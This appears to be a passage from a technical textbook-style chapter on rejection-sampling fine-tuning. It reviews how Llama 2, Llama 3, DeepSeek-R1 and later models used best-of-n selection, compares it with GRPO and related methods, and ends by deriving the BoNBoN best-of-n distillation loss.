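Best-of-4 and keeping the top two of eight both retain a quarter of the candidates and multiply the probability of the very best response by 4. But best-of-4 multiplies the probability of a median response by 0.5, while keeping the top two of eight multiplies it by 0.25. So for the same number of draws and training examples, keeping the top two of eight gives a dataset with fewer mediocre responses, but it covers half as many prompts, with two examples for each.

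## What developers report about their training pipelines

Companies that release large models often publish reports on how they trained them, and many of these describe rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). The models and datasets are far larger than in most of the experiments described so far, but the evidence is observational. The reports rarely include ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component and keep everything else the same. Teams usually change the data, prompts, reward model and training method together, so nobody can tell which change produced an improvement. They may also choose a method because it is stable or easy to run, and they mostly publish pipelines that worked, so the steps that failed can be more informative than the final recipe.

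### Llama 2: five versions

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models. The team started with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 examples from annotators. When they examined 180 examples, they found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so they moved annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. They eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

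The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and the team used them to train five successive versions of the model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Until V4, the only method was RFT. For each version, the team updated the reward models with the latest comparisons and ran one round of RFT, fine-tuning the base model on samples from the most recent model.

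After V4, the team ran PPO on the model that RFT had produced and then sampled from the result. No version used PPO alone, so comparing the versions can't show whether PPO or RFT works better.

The team worked offline, generating and ranking all the responses for a version before fine-tuning on any of them, as some of its members later confirmed in correspondence. Touvron and colleagues say that RFT and PPO differ in breadth and depth, since RFT explores many responses to each prompt from one fixed policy, while PPO draws one response per prompt from a policy that keeps changing. They add that the difference shrinks when RFT runs for several versions. Restarting from the base model doesn't undo earlier selection, because the new training data come from the latest model.

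To estimate how much RFT could gain, Touvron and colleagues plotted the maximum and median reward among N samples, for N up to 100. The median stayed flat while the maximum kept rising, so the gap widened. If scores were Gaussian, the gap would be about 1.5 standard deviations at N = 10 and 2.5 at N = 100. The team interprets the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best response. It is closer to a ceiling on the gain from one round, since Dong and colleagues' models fell well short of best-of-n even after many rounds. The gap is also a difference in proxy reward on training prompts, so some of it may reflect errors in the reward model.

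The helpfulness reward model's errors were common when responses were similar in quality. Its ranking matched the annotators' 81% of the time when they had marked one response as significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure. The best few of 100 candidates will often be close in quality, so the final choice among them may be little better than chance.

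### What changed between versions

The best sampling temperature changed during training. For a model that had already gone through RLHF, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest rewards among 10 to 100 samples, above the range of 0.7 to 1.0 that Lambert suggests. This is probably because training on selected responses makes a model's output less varied, so a higher temperature is needed to produce different candidates. Using the same temperature for every round may therefore lose some of the benefit of sampling.

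The model also lost some skills between versions. Up to V3, the team selected training responses only from the previous version's samples. V3 was better overall than earlier versions but worse at writing rhyming lines of poetry. For later versions, the team added the best samples from all earlier rounds, and they report considerably better performance and no more trouble with the lost skills. They found the problem by reading outputs and give no figures for the fix. Selecting only from the previous version's samples is a plausible cause, because a skill that rarely appears in one version's selected responses will have few examples in the next version's training data.

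Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and Touvron and colleagues trained the smaller models on its selected responses instead of their own. The smaller chat models' good results therefore aren't evidence that those models could have improved by selecting among their own samples. They left the effect of training on the larger model's responses to future work.

To check for overoptimization, the team also scored the models with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. They saw no sign that rewards and human preferences were diverging, and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the proxy stayed fixed while selection increased.

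The size of the reported improvement depended on the judge. When scored by Meta's own reward models, the chat model beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Its lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, although the last version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters, using a different set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called 31.5% of comparisons ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 52%.

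### Llama 3: selected data for supervised training

Meta dropped PPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for models of up to 405 billion parameters. In each round, the team collected new human preferences, used a reward model to select responses, fine-tuned the pretrained model on these responses and other data, and then applied DPO. They also tried PPO and other methods that sample from the current policy, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. The comparison takes up one sentence and includes no figures, so it is weak evidence about the two methods in general.

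For each prompt, the team sampled between 10 and 30 responses and kept the one with the highest reward. The samples usually came from the best checkpoint of the previous round, but the team could switch to whichever checkpoint was best at a particular skill. For coding prompts, they used a separate model trained mostly on code. In later rounds, they added instructions about tone, style and format to the prompts used for sampling. These choices change the pool of candidates before the reward model scores them, so the result is no longer best-of-n from a single reference policy.

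Developers can save memory when they sample many responses to the same prompt. While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every token so far in memory called the key-value cache. A system called PagedAttention assigns this memory in small blocks as a response grows, and lets responses to the same prompt share the blocks that hold the prompt. By using PagedAttention and limiting response length, the team more than doubled the number of responses they could generate in a given time.

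The preferred temperature was lower than in Llama 2, at least for languages other than English. In early rounds the team drew it at random between 0.2 and 1, but high values sometimes made the model switch languages unnecessarily, so they used 0.6 for the last round. They also checked that each response was in the right language and script before using the reward model to select among them. A higher temperature gives more varied responses to select from, but it can also introduce faults that the reward model doesn't detect.

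### Where selection did not help

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the team did not use rejection sampling for tool use, such as calling a search engine, because they had seen no gains from it on their tests. Instead, annotators compared or edited the model's messages one at a time.

Selection also failed at first on code. Some of the selected responses contained bugs, so the team had earlier Llama 3 models grade them for correctness and style and kept only those that passed both checks. This raised the average quality of the responses, but test results got worse because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts, whose responses were more likely to fail. The team recovered by revising the responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. Keeping the highest-scoring responses across all prompts creates the same bias toward easy prompts.

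Data from the 405-billion-parameter model greatly improved the coding skills of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Training the largest model on its own output didn't help, and sometimes made it worse, but feedback from running the code did help. The team checked each solution with a parser and with unit tests the model had written, then asked the model to fix any solution that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. The process produced roughly a million coding dialogues for training.

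These results fit the theory of RFT. A model's own samples contain nothing it couldn't already produce, so any new information must come from the program that selects or corrects them. A smaller model trained on a stronger model's samples can also learn from the samples themselves. But the tests on code did not compare selection by a reward model with selection by execution on the same samples, so they don't show how much each contributed.

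### DeepSeek-R1: sampling after reinforcement learning

Llama 2 and Llama 3 used RFT to avoid or prepare for other kinds of preference training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, put it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek had first trained a model called R1-Zero from its base model with GRPO alone, rewarding correct answers and a required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1, the team used four stages:

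1. Fine-tune the base model on thousands of readable reasoning examples. Many began as correct R1-Zero solutions, which people and another model then rewrote and checked.
2. Train it with GRPO on reasoning problems.
3. Sample from the resulting model, select good responses, and fine-tune the original base model on them together with other data.
4. Train it with reinforcement learning again, on both reasoning and general requests.

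In the third stage, the team sampled several responses per prompt and kept only the correct ones. When a simple rule couldn't check an answer, they used DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, to judge it against the reference answer. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and came largely from the data and methods used for DeepSeek-V3. The full set averaged about 5,400 tokens per example, for a total of more than four billion tokens.

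The report gives test scores after each stage, which makes it more informative than most.

| Test | After first reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on selected and other data | After second reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
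| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general instructions) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

On mathematics and programming, the base model in the middle column matches or beats the model that generated its reasoning data, even though it received only supervised training. Supervised training therefore passed on nearly all of the reasoning skill that reinforcement learning had produced. Because the samples came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, this result doesn't show that RFT could have replaced reinforcement learning.

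The other changes in that column are harder to interpret because the team added new prompts and 200,000 general examples at the same time. They credit the general and software-engineering data for the gains on AlpacaEval and Aider-Polyglot. Scores on factual and Chinese questions fell, and the table doesn't make clear whether selection, the data mix or the restart was responsible.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned smaller open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples. These models reasoned better than the original instruction-tuned versions. As with Llama 2, one round of sampling from a large model produced training data for several smaller ones.

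The team also plans to use rejection sampling where reinforcement learning is too slow. Testing a change to a large software project takes a long time, and reinforcement learning can't update the model until the tests finish. Offline sampling lets a developer run the tests before training and reuse the solutions that pass.

### Before, between and after reinforcement learning

Other developers quickly adopted the DeepSeek recipe, including Alibaba for its larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi for MiMo 7B, according to Lambert's textbook. Later reports describe using the selection step at several points in the pipeline, often to train agents, which are models that act over many steps by using tools or controlling software.

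Some teams use RFT to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains models to answer questions about the weather, using RFT either alone or before reinforcement learning. An attempt qualifies if it gets full marks from the verifier, calls the required tool and follows the format. The team keeps at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. The preference for shorter responses works against the tendency of selection to favour longer ones. About 32% of the 4-billion-parameter model's attempts earned full marks with the required tool, compared with 55% for the 27-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model had fewer successes to learn from.

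*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a loop that adds successful attempts from preliminary reinforcement-learning runs to the supervised fine-tuning data. A trial run can thus improve the starting point for the main run, much as R1-Zero supplied early examples for DeepSeek-R1.

*Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter shopping agent in five planned stages, the second of which is selection. The paper gives two reasons for adding reinforcement learning at the end. RFT reinforces every token of a successful attempt equally, including unnecessary steps, and a problem provides no training signal when every attempt fails, although standard GRPO shares the second limitation. An intermediate stage of preference training brought no overall gain. The model solved 32 of 75 test problems both before and after it, though a test that small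 could easily miss a modest improvement. The paper's final model comes from the third stage, before the preference training.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) has the selection step between two stages of reinforcement learning, as in DeepSeek-R1. Tencent designed this model to interpret images and plan actions for robots. The team started with questions that had known answers but no written reasoning, and drew four responses to each from the model that had completed the first stage. They applied three filters:

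- The final answer had to pass the reward check used in reinforcement learning.
- A language model had to judge the reasoning coherent, free of repetition and based on the image.
- The team favoured questions on which the retained responses agreed.

About one million examples remained. The team mixed them with answer-only examples and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the mixture. They did not continue from the reinforcement-learning model because it had become too narrow. They found one round of this process sufficient.

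With only four draws, the examples probably lean toward easy questions. A question that the model answers correctly half the time has a 94% chance of yielding at least one correct response, while one with a 5% success rate has a 19% chance. The agreement filter also favors easy questions, because correct answers agree most often on questions the model usually gets right. Four draws may still be reasonable for a developer with a very large pool of questions and a model that already solves many of them. The finished model ranked first among models of similar size on 19 of 38 tests, but that result reflects the whole pipeline.

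*MintAct* (2026) uses selection after reinforcement learning to merge several models into one. The team trained separate specialists to operate phones, desktop computers and websites and to use visual tools. Each specialist then attempted tasks in its own area, and a vision-language model kept the successful attempts. For phones, desktops and websites, the specialists made only one pass through the tasks, so there was no best-of-n choice between attempts at the same task. For visual tools, they made four passes because one didn't produce enough correct attempts.

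The filter left about 37,800 examples for phones, 21,000 for desktops, 7,000 for websites and 24,000 for visual tools. The team fine-tuned their earlier supervised model on these for one pass, giving each area a quarter of the training weight. The average website example therefore counted more than five times as much as the average phone example. The team reported better performance in all four areas. Equal weights keep the area with the most successes from dominating the merged model, but they make its web skills depend heavily on a small set of examples and on the judge that approved them.

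## Controlled comparisons with reinforcement learning

Researchers test what reinforcement learning adds to rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) by giving both methods the same starting model, prompts, verifier and number of sampled responses. Two such studies had different results. In one, a version of RFT that drew new samples throughout training came within a point of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In the other, RFT drew all its samples at the start and finished 8 to 11 points behind.

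*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes training methods by where their responses come from and how much weight each response gets. RFT and GRPO differ on both counts, which suggests four explanations for any advantage GRPO has:

- Negative examples: GRPO also learns from the wrong answers that RFT discards.
- Fresh samples: GRPO trains on what the model produces now, including its current mistakes.
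- Prompt filtering: GRPO gets no signal from a prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, so it concentrates on prompts of intermediate difficulty.
- Loss of diversity: training only on correct answers may narrow the model's output and leave later rounds with little to select from.

### A near tie with fresh samples

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each iteration, they sampled four responses from the current model for each of 1,024 prompts. Their version of RAFT trained only on the correct responses, which amounts to a new round of RFT at every iteration. They tuned every method's settings.

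The comparison also included RAFT++, which corrects for changes in the model while it trains on a batch. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, and stops reinforcing a token once that ratio exceeds 1.2. Reinforce, the simplest policy-gradient method, gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of −1. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

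| Method | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | not tested |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ trailed GRPO by 0.2 and 0.8 points, gaps small enough that they could be chance, since the paper doesn't report the spread across training runs. The correction for stale samples added more, 3.8 and 1.7 points. It needed both the weighting and the limit, because weighting alone did worse than plain RAFT.

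RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, then slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, had dropped sharply by then. Xiong and colleagues suspected that the model had stopped exploring, and tested this on LLaMA by raising the limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. Entropy fell less and the later results improved, which supports their explanation.

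An ablation tested which part of GRPO mattered by starting from Reinforce and changing one thing at a time. Removing prompts whose four answers were all wrong gave the largest gain. Removing all-correct prompts did little by itself, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing. Reinforce with both kinds of prompt removed scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on LLaMA, matching GRPO.

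One result doesn't fit the conclusion that GRPO works because of filtering. Subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives all-wrong prompts zero weight, yet it brought no improvement and increased the KL divergence from the starting model. It's also unclear why all-wrong prompts would be harmful. Penalizing every answer in an all-wrong group makes such groups less likely, which raises the chance of a correct answer. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, these groups account for (1 − p)^(n−1)/2 of Reinforce's average push toward correct answers, or about 36% for p = 10% and n = 4. The harm therefore probably comes from noise, or from taking several steps on the same batch, rather than from the average direction of the update.

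### A wide gap when RFT samples once

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic task to compare GRPO with the more common form of RFT, which samples once and then trains. In one problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and give the lower of the two middle values, which is 652. All training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

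The study crossed the two methods with three sets of prompts, for six arms with three random seeds each:

- The easy set had 100 prompts that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts.
- The mixed set had 33 easy prompts, 33 of medium difficulty and 34 hard ones.
- The curated set had the 73 mixed prompts that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts but not every time.

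RFT drew 192 responses per prompt from the base model and trained on every distinct correct one. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight prompts and eight responses per prompt. Both methods used 19,200 rollouts on the easy and mixed sets. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for RFT on each set, but used one recipe from earlier work for GRPO. If GRPO wins, poor tuning of RFT is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

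Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before any training run. A difference counted if it was more than twice the spread between seeds and had the same sign on a separate set of harder problems. In the table, greedy accuracy is accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token. Pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, measured on 100 of the 300 test problems.

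| Training | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy of one random sample | Pass@64 | Greedy answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% | 4.3% |
| RFT, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% | 2.4% |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% | 2.0% |
| RFT, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% | 3.1% |
| RFT, curated, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% | 1.6% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% | 3.0% |
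| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% | 8.7% |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% | 7.6% |
| GRPO, mixed, format reward only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% | 1.0% |

GRPO led by 10.9 points on the curated prompts, 8.4 on the easy ones and 9.2 on the mixed ones, and all three differences met the criterion. Only the curated comparison was in the registered plan, and it departed from that plan because GRPO had 19,200 rollouts while RFT had 14,016 for its 73 prompts. The other two comparisons had equal budgets, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results. Since the three gaps are similar, GRPO's extra rollouts probably don't explain its lead on the curated prompts.

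Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. The base model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the one-round RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. RFT hardly changed greedy accuracy. It raised the accuracy of random samples, but a control run that rewarded any complete answer in the right format, correct or not, raised it more. On GSM8K, the same control scored 93.2%, compared with 92.7% to 93.3% for the GRPO models and 90.9% to 91.9% for one-round RFT. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning in such comparisons may therefore be due to better formatting.

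Every run cut responses off at 4,352 tokens and scored unfinished ones as wrong. GRPO models lost more points to this limit because they tended to write longer answers. Even if every unfinished RFT answer had been right and every unfinished GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On the harder problems, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores. In an exploratory test with twice the limit, GRPO's lead on the curated prompts grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one.

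Neither method improved pass@64. This is the accuracy best-of-64 would have with a perfect verifier, so by that measure the untrained model is at least as good a source of candidates as any of the trained ones. The differences are a few problems out of 100, too few to show that training did harm. The answers are also single integers, so some of the 64 attempts may have been lucky guesses. GRPO clearly turned problems that the model solved occasionally into ones it solved most of the time.

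The study covers one synthetic task, one 4-billion-parameter model and at most 100 training prompts. Running the same model on a different machine changed its test accuracy by up to 2.3 points, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. One-round RFT did not improve on the base model with these prompts, so the 10.9-point gap between RFT and GRPO is about as large as GRPO's gain over the base model. Chaudhry accepts that the gap shows the weakness of this RFT recipe, not of filtered fine-tuning in general.

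### Fresh samples

The simplest explanation for the two studies' different results is that RFT needs fresh samples. Xiong and colleagues drew new samples at every iteration and found a small gap, while Chaudhry drew them once and found a large one. But the studies also differ in the number of prompts, and training for several passes on answers to 100 prompts is more likely to cause overfitting than training on answers to 860,000.

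Chaudhry tested the explanation by splitting RFT on the curated prompts into three rounds of 64 samples per prompt, each drawn from the latest model. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. However, the three-round version also took more training steps and trained on more correct answers, and 3.2 points is not far above the variation between machines. Three refreshes are also far fewer than GRPO's 300, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining 7.7 points more frequent sampling would recover.

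In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on German mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K-style problems in ten languages. Average accuracy was 31.8% before training, 46.3% after supervised fine-tuning on existing solutions, 66.8% after RFT and 71.5% after GRPO. However, the RFT samples came from the GRPO-trained model. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning on selected samples can transfer most of the gains from reinforcement learning to another model, as in DeepSeek-R1, but not that RFT alone could have produced them.

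The language of the solutions may explain much of the gap between supervised fine-tuning and the other two methods. On a second mathematics test, the GRPO model trained on German never kept its reasoning in German for German questions, while the supervised model did so 99% of the time. When the team added a reward for staying in the question's language, the GRPO model's average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. Without this reward, the model could switch to a language in which it reasons better, and the RFT samples probably inherited that language.

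### Prompt filtering

If GRPO's advantage came from ignoring uninformative prompts, RFT should improve when a developer removes those prompts in advance. Chaudhry predicted that this would close most of the gap with GRPO, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set. The result gives no evidence that curation helps, though the difference is too small to show that it hurts.

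RFT already ignores prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong, because they provide no correct answer to train on. It therefore already does the kind of filtering that helped Reinforce most in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues. Curation removed seven easy prompts and 20 hard ones. With 192 samples per prompt, RFT had found correct answers to 95 of the 100 mixed prompts, so about 15 of the discarded hard prompts had correct answers it could have trained on.

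How much weight each remaining prompt gets may matter more. Hard prompts made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of RFT's 7,961 training examples, about 7%. GRPO draws eight responses each time it selects a prompt, regardless of difficulty. In the last 25 steps on the mixed set, 61–70% of its groups provided no signal, compared with 26–29% at the start, so its effective training set kept shifting toward prompts the model had not yet mastered. Capping the examples per prompt, or using the equal weighting behind the log-success objective, would also shift RFT toward such prompts, but Chaudhry didn't test either.

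Filtering may work better in other settings. Chaudhry cites Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that supervised fine-tuning on a difficulty-filtered set could surpass GRPO on unfamiliar image tasks. They trained their models on correct labels rather than on the models' own sampled reasoning, so the number of examples per prompt didn't depend on how often the model succeeded.

### Negative examples

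In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems, sampling new answers throughout training. One version learned only from correct answers, much like RAFT, and another learned only from wrong answers, by lowering their probability. The table shows pass@k on the MATH test problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
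|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 76.0% | 88.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 78.3% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 82.4% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 82.6% | 89.6% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 81.7% | 88.4% | 95.5% |
| Both, with correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 82.8% | 90.2% | 96.7% |

Training only on wrong answers worked almost as well as GRPO when the model gave one answer per problem, and better when it gave many. The difference between training on wrong answers and training on correct ones was clearer with Qwen3-4B, which was used with its reasoning mode switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with reasoning on, while training on correct answers didn't improve its accuracy.

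This is surprising because Davis and Recht's result implies that learning only from correct answers and learning only from wrong ones should have the same average effect. But training takes many steps on small batches, and the noise differs between the two. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly and uses two methods equally often. Training on its correct answers still favours whichever method happens to appear more often in the latest batch, so the balance can drift until one method dominates. Training only on wrong answers leaves the model unchanged, because it produces none.

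Later work limits the finding to certain models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on three models, comparing training on only correct or only wrong answers with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses all the answers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either kind of feedback alone raised the training reward, though less than both together. On a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, either kind alone made reasoning worse. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without working through the problem when trained only on correct answers. When trained only on wrong answers, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that either signal can work when a model is already strong at the task, and that correct answers are the better signal when it is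 weak. Penalizing an error helps only if the model's next most likely answers are good.

A model can learn from negative examples without reinforcement learning. *NFT* (2025) describes a supervised method that also learns from the model's wrong answers. The method substantially improved on supervised baselines and performed about as well as GRPO. The two methods are mathematically equivalent when every update uses fresh samples.

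Failed attempts can also contain useful steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026), from JetBrains, studies agents that fix software bugs. An attempt consists of many steps, and ordinary RFT discards all of them if the final code fails its tests. The team had Claude 4 Sonnet mark the harmful steps in failed attempts. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the other steps, leaving the harmful ones visible as context so the model could learn to recover from them. The attempts came from a stronger teacher model. The table shows the share of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

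| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successful attempts (RFT) | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| The same 10,000, without loss on harmful steps in failures | 32.2% |

The gain over RFT is 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3, even though Claude found only 28% of the steps that people had marked as harmful. Training on failed attempts alone worked nearly as well as training on successful ones. With 5,000 failures, the result was 28.5% without masking and 29.7% with harmful steps masked, averaged over several training runs. Masking harmful steps in the successful attempts as well lowered the result to 29.4%, probably because the labels were not accurate enough to improve on attempts that had already passed the tests. The study has no reinforcement-learning arm, and the method never penalizes a bad step, so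 the results show what is lost by discarding whole attempts but not the value of negative feedback.

### Loss of diversity

In the clearest demonstration of the drawbacks of positive-only training, Zhu and colleagues found that it raised MATH accuracy for one answer by 10.9 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, with pass@k below the base model's from k = 4 onward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of entropy in reinforcement learning mainly to tokens with positive weights, the only kind that RFT uses. GRPO and PPO also reinforce correct answers, and both ended slightly below the base model at pass@256. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes the same pattern across several reinforcement learning algorithms and tasks, and argues that easy prompts benefit from a narrower distribution while prompts at the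 edge of a model's ability need variety.

Loss of diversity can explain why RAFT++ stalled in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, because each iteration sampled from an increasingly narrow model. But it can't explain why RFT fell behind in Chaudhry's one-round comparison, where every training sample came from the unchanged base model. Both methods also had about the same pass@64 scores in that comparison.

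The choice of training method matters more to a developer who plans to use best-of-n after training. On MATH, best-of-2 from the base model with a perfect verifier would score 76.0%, about the same as a single answer from the GRPO model. By n = 8, starting from the GRPO model no longer gives an advantage, and a model trained only on correct answers is a worse starting point than the base model. These figures assume that the verifier is available when users ask their questions, which is rarely true outside code and formal proof.

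### When the reward is learned

All the controlled comparisons above use answers that a program can check. There is much less evidence on how the methods compare when a learned reward model scores the answers. In AlpacaFarm, PPO beat one round of RFT, but PPO kept sampling new answers during training while RFT sampled only once. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n using a simulated judge, but they did not train an RFT model.

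Fresh samples carry more risk with a learned reward than with a reliable verifier, because a model that keeps training against the same scorer has more chances to find its errors. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) saw a related problem in voice agents built on Qwen3-8B. They trained several models on conversations from a stronger teacher, then trained some of them further using reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. That judge preferred the models' responses when they reasoned between pieces of speech, but a judge from another model family preferred them without that reasoning. Every model also met fewer items on a factual checklist when it reasoned.

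In later stages, Li and Shi replaced the judge with rewards that a program could check. RFT on whole conversations corrected some bad habits, but it pushed the model toward brevity everywhere and weakened its ability to chain several tool calls. Preference optimization improved results on some goals but worsened them on others. Reinforcement learning with a reward adapted to each type of task improved every measure of correctness and raised task completion from 48% to about 73%. The reward changed along with the method, and the stages had no common budget, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

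## Training a model to imitate best-of-n

In *AlpacaFarm*, rejection-sampling fine-tuning recovered only part of the gain from best-of-n. Best-of-n distillation is designed to recover more by using both samples from the best-of-n distribution and the formula for it. Other methods keep best-of-n at inference and train the model to generate better candidates.

### Why winners alone are not enough

Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners minimizes KL(π_n ‖ π_θ), where π_n is the best-of-n distribution and π_θ is the model in training. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the optimal π_θ is π_n itself. But Gui and colleagues found that in practice this fine-tuning barely improved on the reference model.

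The size of the training signal helps explain why. A perfect imitator of best-of-8 would have an average loss on the winners only 1.2 nats per response lower than the reference model's. This difference is the KL divergence between the best-of-8 distribution and the reference model. A 100-token response with a loss of about one nat per token has a total loss of about 100 nats. Nearly all of that loss comes from ordinary variation in wording, which makes the small part that distinguishes winners hard to learn from a limited sample.

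The loss also never uses scores for the fine-tuned model's own responses, so the model can drift from the reference policy in ways that don't raise the reward. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* when they trained on winners with n between 10 and 600. The models moved further from the reference policy than other trained models did, without a good trade-off between reward and KL.

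### BoNBoN: learning from the best and the worst

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, also uses the lowest-scoring response in each batch. Without ties, best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n u^(n−1), where u is its quantile. Relative to the reference policy, the log-ratio between the best and worst responses should therefore rise by (n − 1)(log u_best − log u_worst). The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so the average rise is

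T_n = (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and 18.15 for n = 8. The contrastive part of the loss is the squared distance from this target:

[log(π_θ(best)/π_θ(worst)) − log(π_ref(best)/π_ref(worst)) − T_n]²

The loss has the same form as the IPO loss with its coefficient β set to 1/(2T_n), or about 0.028 for n = 8. Since n determines β, the developer doesn't have to tune β.

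Used alone, the contrastive loss has a loophole. It can fall when both responses become less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other responses, which in practice were often very long. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the supervised loss on the best response:

α × supervised loss + (1 − α) × contrastive loss

The team set α to 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally.

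The best-of-n policy minimizes the supervised loss but not the contrastive loss, although Gui and colleagues describe it as the minimum of both. The policy that minimizes the contrastive loss matches best-of-n only in the average log-ratio. For n = 2, it multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(2u) instead of 2u. The practical difference is small, with a win rate of 65.7% instead of 66.7%.

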